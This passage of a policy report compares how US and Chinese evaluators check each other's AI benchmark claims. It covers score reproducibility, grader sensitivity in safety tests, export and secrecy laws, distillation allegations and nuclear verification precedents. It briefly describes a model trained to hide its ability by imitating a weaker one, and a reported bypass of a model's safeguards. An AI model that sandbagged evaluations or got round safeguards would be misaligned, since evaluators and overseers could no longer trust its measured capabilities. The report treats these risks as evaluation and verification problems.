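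Moonshot's comparison with American models had a different weakness. Moonshot mostly quoted other companies' published scores and retested their models only when it couldn't find any. This is common. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight reran the competing models under one set-up.

One of Moonshot's own retests favoured a competitor. GPT-5 had scored 65.6% on a set of mathematical olympiad questions in the paper that introduced the test. Moonshot retested the model through OpenAI's official service, got 76% and published the higher score.

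### GLM-5.2: matching scores and a disputed claim

GLM-5.2 has three sets of scores to compare. Z.ai published its own in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, and the testing company Artificial Analysis published results on the day of release in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

| Test | Z.ai | CAISI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
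| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.2% | 91.4% | 89% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 40.5% | Not reported | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0% | Not reported | 78% |

Repeat tests came close to Z.ai's published scores. The largest gap is three points, on Terminal-Bench, and a gap of that size would reach two standard errors only with about 1,450 tasks per score. Something as simple as a memory limit could have caused the gap. Anthropic ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six resource settings after noticing that a brief spike in memory use can end a task early when the model would otherwise have finished it.

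CAISI repeated GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics contest mainly to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. It used a compressed version of the weights, which Z.ai also appears to serve to customers, and wanted to check that compression had not made the model much worse. CAISI says it reproduced both results, but does not give its own score for the contest, where Z.ai had reported 99.2%.

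Z.ai and CAISI disagree about GLM-5.2's programming ability. Z.ai ranked it between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, when all three use a similar number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. CAISI replied that on its secret programming test, PortBench, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors.

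PortBench can't show that any of Z.ai's scores is false, because Z.ai never ran it. But other evidence also suggests that Z.ai's summary was generous. When CAISI ran the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. Z.ai's own table has GLM-5.2 behind Opus 4.8 in eight of nine programming rows. Some of the gaps are small, but on SWE-Marathon, which an outside company ran, GLM-5.2 scored 13% and Opus 4.8 scored 26%.

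The token limit might explain part of the gap. CAISI allowed one million tokens per PortBench task, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a reduced rate. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 writes about 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 24,000 to 37,000 for three other open models, so a fixed limit could cut it off more often. CAISI does not report how many attempts hit the limit. But Z.ai's claim was about performance at similar token use, so capping tokens is a reasonable way to test it.

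### Checks by non-government testers

The broadest independent check of developers' honesty covers one test, GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers in the United States, China and France, and compared its own scores with the published ones. It found no significant difference for any of them. DeepSeek had reported 0.2 points less for R1 than Epoch measured, and Alibaba 0.4 points more for Qwen 3. Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch's by the most, 2.8 points.

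Developers reported seven of the eight scores, and six of those were higher than Epoch's. The seven averaged about one point above Epoch's, a difference of only about one standard error that may be due to chance. Epoch's margins of error were also wide enough that an exaggeration of three points would usually have gone undetected. And developers have little reason to cheat on GPQA, since anyone can check a score for a few dollars' worth of computing. Repeating their results on expensive agent tests would be a better check on their honesty.

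Independent testers can also mismeasure a model, particularly a new open-weight one, because many access it through a hosting company rather than run it themselves. In Epoch's trials, some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a recent model, than established ones. A low score for a Chinese model in the week of its release could therefore come from the host's errors. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

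### Errors that survive repetition

Repeating a test averages out random error but doesn't remove a mistake that all the testers share. If every score is off by the same amount *b*, and each also has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, the typical error of the average of *k* scores is √(*b*² + *σ*²/*k*). With a shared error of 5 points and a random error of 3, a single test is typically off by 5.8 points and the average of ten by 5.1, and more repetitions can't bring the typical error below 5.

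Moonshot came across an error of this sort while running Humanity's Last Exam. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51.3% when it could search the web freely. Moonshot suspected that test material on Hugging Face was leaking into the results, so it blocked the site and published the new score of 44.9%. If every tester had left the site open, they would all have agreed on a score about six points higher.

Western evaluators share software as well as questions. CAISI and Epoch AI both run tests on Inspect, a program from UK AISI, so a fault in it could affect all three. Both sides also use some of the same graders. Moonshot and Z.ai each used an OpenAI model to mark Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch acknowledges that its comparison of GPQA scores would not detect a bias in its own method. Agreement at about 90% also would not rule out that GLM-5.2 had memorised some of the public questions. To catch shared errors,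 a second team has to deliberately change something, such as the software, the grader or the questions.

### Chinese tests of American models

For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote or collected new problems, including 41 from recent university courses, and ran each one four times. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did best on the text problems. In a later update, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved most of the text problems, and the team decided to stop updating that part of the test.

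The team also found that open-weight reasoning models seemed more vulnerable to harmful prompts and jailbreaks. CAISI published much the same finding about DeepSeek's models that month. The Beijing result supports CAISI's more strongly than a rerun would, because a Chinese institution with no interest in helping the US Commerce Department reached it using its own prompts. It also supports the complaint from CAISI's critics that the weakness may come more from how developers build open models in general than from anything specific to Chinese developers.

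Other Chinese groups also test American models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Fudan University, reports safety tests of Chinese models and models from three American companies. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu and colleagues used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges that CAISI has also used. No model on the laboratory's list appears in CAISI's Cybench results for Kimi K2 Thinking and its competitors, so the two evaluators cannot use those results to check each other's work. They could fix this with little effort by both running Cybench on one American and one Chinese open-weight model.

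### Open models stay put and closed ones don't

Partway through the Beijing team's work, DeepSeek released V3.1 and withdrew the older V3 and R1 from its own service. The team switched to other companies that hosted the older models, which was possible only because the weights were public. It had no such option for GPT-5, which passes each question to one of several underlying models. The team warned that this routing could make results unstable and hard to reproduce.

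The owner of a closed model can also withdraw it. Z.ai's comparisons in June 2026 left out Anthropic's strongest models because Anthropic had pulled Fable shortly after launch and never broadly released Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report does include Mythos Preview, with some safeguards switched off. Even without the legal limits on its access to American models, a Chinese laboratory could rerun CAISI's tests only on GLM-5.2, not on Mythos Preview, so it would have to take the size of the American lead on trust.

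This imbalance depends more on release policy than on nationality. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, while Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed. For closed models from either country, evaluators can record the exact version and save every answer, so that others can at least reanalyse the results after the model is withdrawn.

### Do repeated ability scores say anything about safety?

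Repeating an ability test gives direct evidence about safety when the ability itself is the danger, as with hacking, but little evidence otherwise. Z.ai's accurate science score is a reason to trust its record-keeping, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 refuses dangerous requests. Z.ai reported no results for cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had nothing to repeat in those areas and had to make its own measurements.

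CAISI's cyber safeguards test is hard for anyone else to repeat because its 30 requests are secret. The test is also small, so a model that refused all 30 might still comply with up to about 10% of similar requests, and a single different answer would change the score by more than three percentage points.

Public safety tests let outsiders compare more models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores 14 of them from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, Kimi K2 scored 0.58 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.52. The older American GPT-4o, at 0.57, was close to the Chinese models, and the French Mistral Large scored lowest, at 0.17. Language also affected scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English but 0.53 across four languages. If a Chinese evaluator translated an American test and got a lower score, the two results would not necessarily conflict.

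Safety scores also depend heavily on the grader, which is usually an AI model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one grader twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it called harmful ranged from 13% to 38%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the range was only 3% to 5%. Two honest evaluators who differed only in how they worded the grader's instructions could therefore seem to disagree sharply about a Chinese model while agreeing about an American one.

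Most of that variation came from copyright, where the harmful share varied by 40 points, compared with about 4 points for chemical and biological requests and for cybercrime. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern. Their five benchmarks ranked models alike on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy or hate speech. So repeated safety tests should work best on the weapons and hacking questions that matter most between governments.

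Answers also vary from one run to the next. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) put 401 prompts from two safety-related benchmarks to AI models three times each, and up to 21% of the prompts drew inconsistent responses. A government that wants to check a rival's safety result should therefore first ask for the saved answers and the grader's exact instructions. Regrading the saved answers takes little effort, and if the score changes, the dispute is about the definition of harm and rerunning the model will not settle it.

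## Legal and security barriers to testing a rival's unreleased models

American and Chinese evaluators can repeat each other's tests on models that are already public, but by then the developer has made the most important decision, whether to release the model. To inform that decision, a foreign evaluator would have to test the model while only the developer has it. There is no public record of a Chinese evaluator doing this with an American model, or the reverse.

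### Four levels of access

How far a developer would have to open up depends on the claim in dispute.

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What the developer exposes | What the evaluator exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public service, opened early | Whether the product refuses harmful requests, and a minimum for its ability | Answers that someone could use to train another model | Its questions |
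| The same service with safeguards off | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A working tool for attacks | Its questions, including the most dangerous |
| Testing on the developer's premises | Which version ran, with what settings, and the full records | Details of the model's design and the site's security | Its questions, methods and staff |
| Possession of the weights | Nearly everything, including abilities that appear only after retraining | The model itself, permanently | Almost nothing |

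The first level is enough to check a claim that a model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, but not a claim that it can't break into networks, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do.

At both of these levels, the evaluator types questions into an interface and has to trust the developer not to send them to a weaker model than the one promised. On the developer's premises, the evaluator can watch staff load the model, record a hash of the model file, and return after the launch to check that customers are getting the same file.

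Evaluators can check some claims only if they have the model's weights. For example, if a developer has trained a model to imitate a weaker one, retraining it on a few worked examples will often restore the hidden ability. Evaluators with the weights can also repeat the test whenever a better method appears.

The developer gives up more at each level, but the evaluator's questions are safe only at the last level, where the evaluator can run the model on its own computers. The developer therefore prefers the first level in the table and the evaluator prefers the last, unless technical methods can prove what a test did without revealing the weights or the questions.

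### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and some foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce later lifted the requirement for both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and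 they were available again on 1 July.

The letter made no distinction between allies and rivals, so under its terms UK AISI would have needed a licence to test either model, just as CAICT would.

It is still unclear whether Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control: a model's weights, dangerous material it writes, and any use of the running model.

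Restrictions on sharing a model's weights have the firmest legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a "release" of technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California counts as exporting it to China. So testing a model in the United States doesn't avoid export law if visiting evaluators can read the weights or source code.

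Whether export controls cover remote use is much more doubtful. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this position through several advisory opinions. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

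Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak. Under the regulations, potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada challenged the order in court in June. Because Commerce has dropped the order, the court may never have to decide whether access amounts to release.

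The third category, technology, could affect test reports. The regulations define it to include "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes. If a hacking test produced a working attack, an American evaluator might then need a licence to show it to Beijing, even if the model itself stayed on site.

Under Commerce's older interpretation, an American company that gave a Chinese evaluator a login would probably not have broken export law, but the company could not count on that interpretation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately through an "is-informed" letter, and that it keeps these letters private. A foreign evaluator could plan a test for months without knowing that its host had received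 one. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June action had no interagency review and needed none.

Export restrictions also depend on who receives the model. In March 2025, Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which tests models, to its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it any item subject to the export regulations. The June letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries that include China. If Beijing set up an official evaluator with its security services involved, American companies would have to consider whether that rule applied.

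### Rented chips and closed accounts

In November 2026 Commerce changed the rules again, deleting the only export-control category written for model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

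"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. A safety test of a single model needs far fewer. However, the threshold seems to apply to everything a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies to such companies, so a small Chinese evaluator could find that other Chinese customers had already used up the allowance. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving these customers must also identify their end users. An evaluator that rented chips abroad to keep a test confidential would therefore have to give its name.

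For closed American models, the more immediate obstacle is the companies' own terms. OpenAI does not offer its services in China. In September 2025, Anthropic also excluded companies majority-owned from within China, wherever they operate. The companies could waive these private rules for an evaluator at any time, but neither has announced that it would.

Chinese researchers have tested American models despite bans on Chinese accounts. If any of them used the grey-market relay services that China's security ministry has warned about, they could not be sure which model had answered, because a relay operator can save money by substituting a cheaper one. Such bans may therefore reduce the quality of Chinese test results more than the number of tests.

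American evaluators can test released Chinese models more easily. Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers in October, and Microsoft already offered DeepSeek's R1, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Their difficulty comes from US government restrictions. The same article cites a 27 October notice that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems. CAISI belongs to a civilian agency, so it would presumably need an exception or an isolated system to keep testing DeepSeek's models.

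### The American framework for testing before release

The executive order of June 2026 created the closest thing the United States has to an official route for pre-release testing. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for cyber ability.
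2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners".
4. The government helps to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

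Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Access is subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *New AI Executive Order*, describes these protections as critical for developers who worry about foreign espionage. Developers who fear that spies could reach their models through their own government are unlikely to give a rival government access.

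The timetable also leaves little time for a foreign evaluator. If American agencies used their full 30 days and a second government then repeated the test, the trusted partners would wait longer for a model they want for defence.

Officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. It notes that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and that the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is still unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote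 the think tank's article, so the two are not independent assessments. But the question is open regardless, because nobody outside the scheme can see its terms. Even a friendly government can't tell whether an American company that declines a test is unwilling or has promised not to take part.

### What Chinese law forbids and leaves uncertain

Chinese law creates comparable obstacles for an American evaluator. They come from several broad laws, and the main ones do not mention model weights or safety tests.

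China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. CAISI cannot punish anyone, so it doesn't obviously count as a law-enforcement body. But it belongs to the same US department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which does have enforcement powers, so a cautious Chinese company would want approval first.

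Chinese companies also need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Rules from March 2024 exempt data that no authority has designated or announced as important. Transcripts from an ordinary chatbot would probably be exempt, but a ministry could designate a frontier model's weights or its results on hacking tests as important at any time.

A 2021 regulation on software vulnerabilities more directly restricts the sharing of one kind of test result. People who find an undisclosed security flaw in a network product may not give the details to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. If CAICT found that a Chinese model could exploit an unknown flaw in an American browser, it could tell the browser's maker but not CAISI. It is less clear whether the rule covers a method for bypassing an AI model's safeguards, because the drafters had conventional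 software in mind.

China's secrecy laws are broader still. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology and requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if released. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents, data and other items "related to national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. An American tester who left Beijing with the logs of an unreleased model would be relying on officials not to apply that phrase to the logs. A Chinese tester leaving California with similar logs would face a similar risk, since American law makes it a serious crime to take trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit. A written agreement would help in either country, though more against a trade-secrets charge than against an accusation of spying.

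China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. Since 2020, the catalogue has included some AI techniques, such as speech interfaces and personalised recommendations, but not large language models in general.

These laws have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, or the Shanghai AI Laboratory from publishing those models' scores. The legal uncertainty mainly affects unreleased models and undisclosed security flaws, both of which a pre-release test deals with. Both governments can decide after a disclosure that it was illegal, so a developer's lawyers will tend to advise against the test even where no law forbids it.

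### Theft, weaknesses and dangerous questions

Developers would have reasons to withhold their models' weights even if both governments removed the legal obstacles. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in under a day. Nobody can retrieve a copied file, so a developer would give weights to a rival's evaluator only if it was prepared to lose control of them.

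A test can also give a rival a weakness to exploit. The June order began when a company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The result led to the models' withdrawal even though the company, the developer and the government, all American, could not agree on how serious it was. A developer that remembers this will hesitate to invite testers whose government would like its product off the market.

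A rival's evaluator might also conceal a flaw so that its intelligence service could exploit it later. If the evaluator does report the flaw, the developer may have to tell its own government. China's 2021 regulation requires makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The American order of June 2026 sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that involves the NSA, though companies join voluntarily. An evaluator that reports a flaw in confidence should expect that the other government may learn of it before anyone has fixed it.

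The evaluator also has secrets to protect, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every test question, including dangerous ones about biological weapons. US agencies could not run their classified cyber benchmark on a Chinese company's servers without showing the company the tasks. If they substituted harmless tasks, they would learn less about the danger that concerns them.

### The distillation dispute

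Distillation has caused the most open conflict of these fears. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say they spread their requests across cloud providers and resellers, shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and used relay services to get round geographic restrictions.

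China had already rejected similar charges during the summer, when American officials threatened sanctions after the release of Kimi K3. The commerce ministry replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with a short commentary, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies distil American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Those positions are in tension, though both could be true.

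After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress came from self-reliance, and called on Washington to stop its "smears". According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, she did not address the allegations about particular companies or the technical account of how those companies routed their requests. The article also notes that distillation is not obviously illegal. Outsiders would need the developers' access logs to confirm the US allegations.

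The dispute makes testing harder because an evaluator looks a lot like a distiller. Both send large numbers of difficult, automated questions, and both want to read the model's full reasoning, which the agencies list among the things Chinese companies try to extract. But an evaluator would need far less output. Suppose one ran CAISI's 285 hacking challenges five times each, and the model wrote 43,000 tokens per attempt, as GLM-5.2 did per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. The total would be about 61 million tokens, or 3% of two billion. A developer could cap the volume at roughly that level and let evaluators read the reasoning on its premises without taking copies.

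A company that shared its model's reasoning records would still have to trust the people who read them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and tests models, so an American company could reasonably fear that its records would help train a competing model. A Chinese company could object to CAISI on similar grounds, because CAISI builds no models but works closely with the American companies that do.

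### Why open weights come too late

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these barriers. The evaluator then needs no account, visa or permission, and can keep its test questions on its own machines. American export rules also generally exempt technology that is already public.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses control of the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out a month after the model's release, so even if CAISI had found something intolerable, anyone who wanted a copy could already have downloaded one. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. Foreign evaluators therefore have the best access to the models that are hardest to withdraw, though their results can still help buyers choose and defenders prepare.

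A company that plans to publish a model's weights could give them to a foreign evaluator a few weeks earlier. It would lose little secrecy, because the weights will soon be public, and a bad result could still delay the release. This seems the least risky way for the United States and China to begin. Beijing could object that the exchange would be uneven, since Chinese companies publish more of their leading models and the strongest American ones would stay closed. Washington could offer early access to hosted versions of closed models in return, but it would need the companies' consent.

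### Whether evaluators could get an exemption

Neither government appears to have proposed an exemption for a rival's evaluators, although officials have written other narrow exceptions. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, two weeks after the original order, covered named partners and their foreign employees. The November chip rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, because they "do not pose the same national security threat", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its summary mentions no exemption for safety testing, though Commerce will consider licence applications case by case.

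American export rules offer a more useful precedent because they control technology for "intrusion software" (tools for breaking into computers) but exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. Industry also pushed for this exemption after researchers complained that earlier drafts would outlaw ordinary security work. China's 2021 regulation has a similar exception for reports to the maker of the affected product. So both countries already let an evaluator report a flaw to a foreign developer, even where they restrict what it can tell a foreign government.

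An exemption for safety tests could build on that. It would have to name the evaluators, limit them to a hosted model, forbid them to train on its answers, and state which results they may take back to their own country. Commerce could put these terms in a licence or a letter, and the Chinese authorities could give written approval in advance. The term on sharing results would be the hardest to negotiate, because results that reach only the developer would not help the rival government that wanted to check the model.

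## What arms control data exchanges show about trusting a rival's measurements

No state AI evaluator is publicly known to have tested a rival's unreleased model, but nuclear inspectors gained comparable access decades ago. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors took measurements at each other's missile bases and brought the results home, while each country kept thousands of warheads aimed at the other. The two sides found several ways to make a rival's figures usable, and some suit AI tests better than others.

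### Declarations that inspectors could sample

The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until 2026. Each country could deploy 1,550 warheads and had to take part in a data exchange, a duty to give its rival regular declarations about its own weapons. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the main parts:

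- Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base.
- Between declarations, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status.
- Up to ten times a year, inspectors visited a base that held deployed missiles. Their hosts declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted.

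Detailed declarations make lying harder. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that a rival would need to know about many bases to disprove a national total declared by Russia, but one visit can expose a lie if Russia declares a figure for each base. Details can also contradict each other. Syria said it had bought a large amount of barite, a mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration.

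Sampling works best against large violations. Suppose a country secretly added one warhead to 30 of its 300 missiles, exceeding its declared total by about 2% of the treaty limit. If inspectors chose missiles at random, each inspection would have a 10% chance of finding an extra warhead, and ten inspections would have a 65% chance. If the country cheated on 90 missiles, ten inspections would have a 97% chance. Gottemoeller (2020), in *The New START Verification Regime*, considers verification good enough if it detects cheating before the cheater gains a strategic advantage, a standard that suits these odds. She was the chief American negotiator, so she is defending her own work.

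Her team also wanted a unique number for every missile, so that nobody could pass one off as another. The Russians raised many objections, even claiming that painted numbers would interfere with flight. After the two presidents discussed it, the sides agreed to use the serial numbers their armed forces already had.

An AI evaluator could make a similar declaration every few months, listing each model it had tested, a hash of the model file and the result of every task. A rival's testers would choose some of the results and watch those tests being rerun. The hash would serve as a serial number, but unlike a missile, a model file can be copied without limit, and the smallest update gives it a new hash. A rerun would also be harder to interpret than a warhead count, because a model's results can vary between runs. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will fail 70% of the reruns, so testers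 would have to repeat the task many times before they could call the declaration false.

Critics of New START thought its checks were too weak, and the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) called them less rigorous than those of the earlier START treaty. START assumed that each missile carried the largest number of warheads seen in its flight tests. Gottemoeller replies that this rule counted eight warheads on American submarine missiles that sometimes carried no more than four, so counting the actual warheads was more accurate. For AI, the older rule may be better, because a model's best result so far is a safer guide to its danger than its latest one.

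### After the declarations stopped

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. On 28 February 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and stopped providing declarations and notifications the same day. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

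American officials could still watch Russian forces with satellites and other intelligence, and the State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits in 2024. But without the precise figures from the data exchange, it could no longer tell whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads, and thought that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year.

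New START expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down an offer from President Putin to keep observing its central limits, and no negotiations on a replacement had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks at Shenzhen on 19 November, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

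Two governments that exchange AI test results should therefore expect the exchange to stop in a crisis, when they would most want it. The closest AI equivalent to satellite monitoring is testing a model that is already public, since a rival can do that without an inspection. Nuclear treaties protected satellite monitoring, and Gottemoeller recalls that a promise not to interfere with it, for instance by draping nets over mobile missiles, was one of the easiest points to settle. American companies now block users in China from their public services, and a similar promise for AI could stop companies from blocking a rival's named evaluators.

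### A dispute over the size of Soviet explosions

Inspectors can count warheads, but evaluators have to infer how dangerous an AI model is from indirect signs. Seismologists had the same difficulty with underground nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each explosion to a yield, or energy, of 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated Soviet yields from distant earthquake sensors, with a formula of this kind:

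magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

The value of *a* depends on the rock under the test site. The Americans knew it for their own site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that carries the waves better, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal abroad. If the difference was 0.35 magnitude units and *b* was 0.75, both typical figures, an analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. For example, the analyst would estimate the yield of a legal 150-kiloton test at about 440 kilotons.

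American analysts adjusted their seismic estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields for the rock at the test site, but they disagreed about how much to adjust. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Analysts could have made the same accusation after measuring honestly, much as an honest evaluator can get a low score for a foreign model by running it with unsuitable software.

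Scientists outside government made the first attempt at a remedy. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' test sites. The first station near Semipalatinsk was working by July, during a pause in Soviet testing. When the tests resumed in 1987, the Soviet authorities made the scientists switch the stations off during each explosion. The stations therefore could not measure the disputed explosions, but they showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves. They also set a precedent for foreign scientists operating instruments beside one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union.

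Such cooperation depends on governments not interfering with the scientists involved. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, had been detained in China on spying charges for more than 18 months by July 2026, according to his supporters and a US senator (Valerio and McCarthy, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, 2026). His case might make AI testers hesitate if a government asked them to visit a rival's laboratory.

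### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one nuclear explosion at each other's test site. The United States set off its explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two governments had agreed to yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, close to the disputed limit.

The visiting scientists measured the yield directly. Engineers using the American method, CORRTEX, lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments on the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers could calculate the yield from the timing without relying on distant sensors. The two governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site, which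 seismologists could use to correct their formulas.

*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres to estimate the Soviet explosion at 118 kilotons, well inside the agreed range. The formula came from Nevada, but it was for a type of wave that travels through the earth's crust and mostly avoids the hot rock below. That wave behaved similarly at both sites, so using it removed much of the error.

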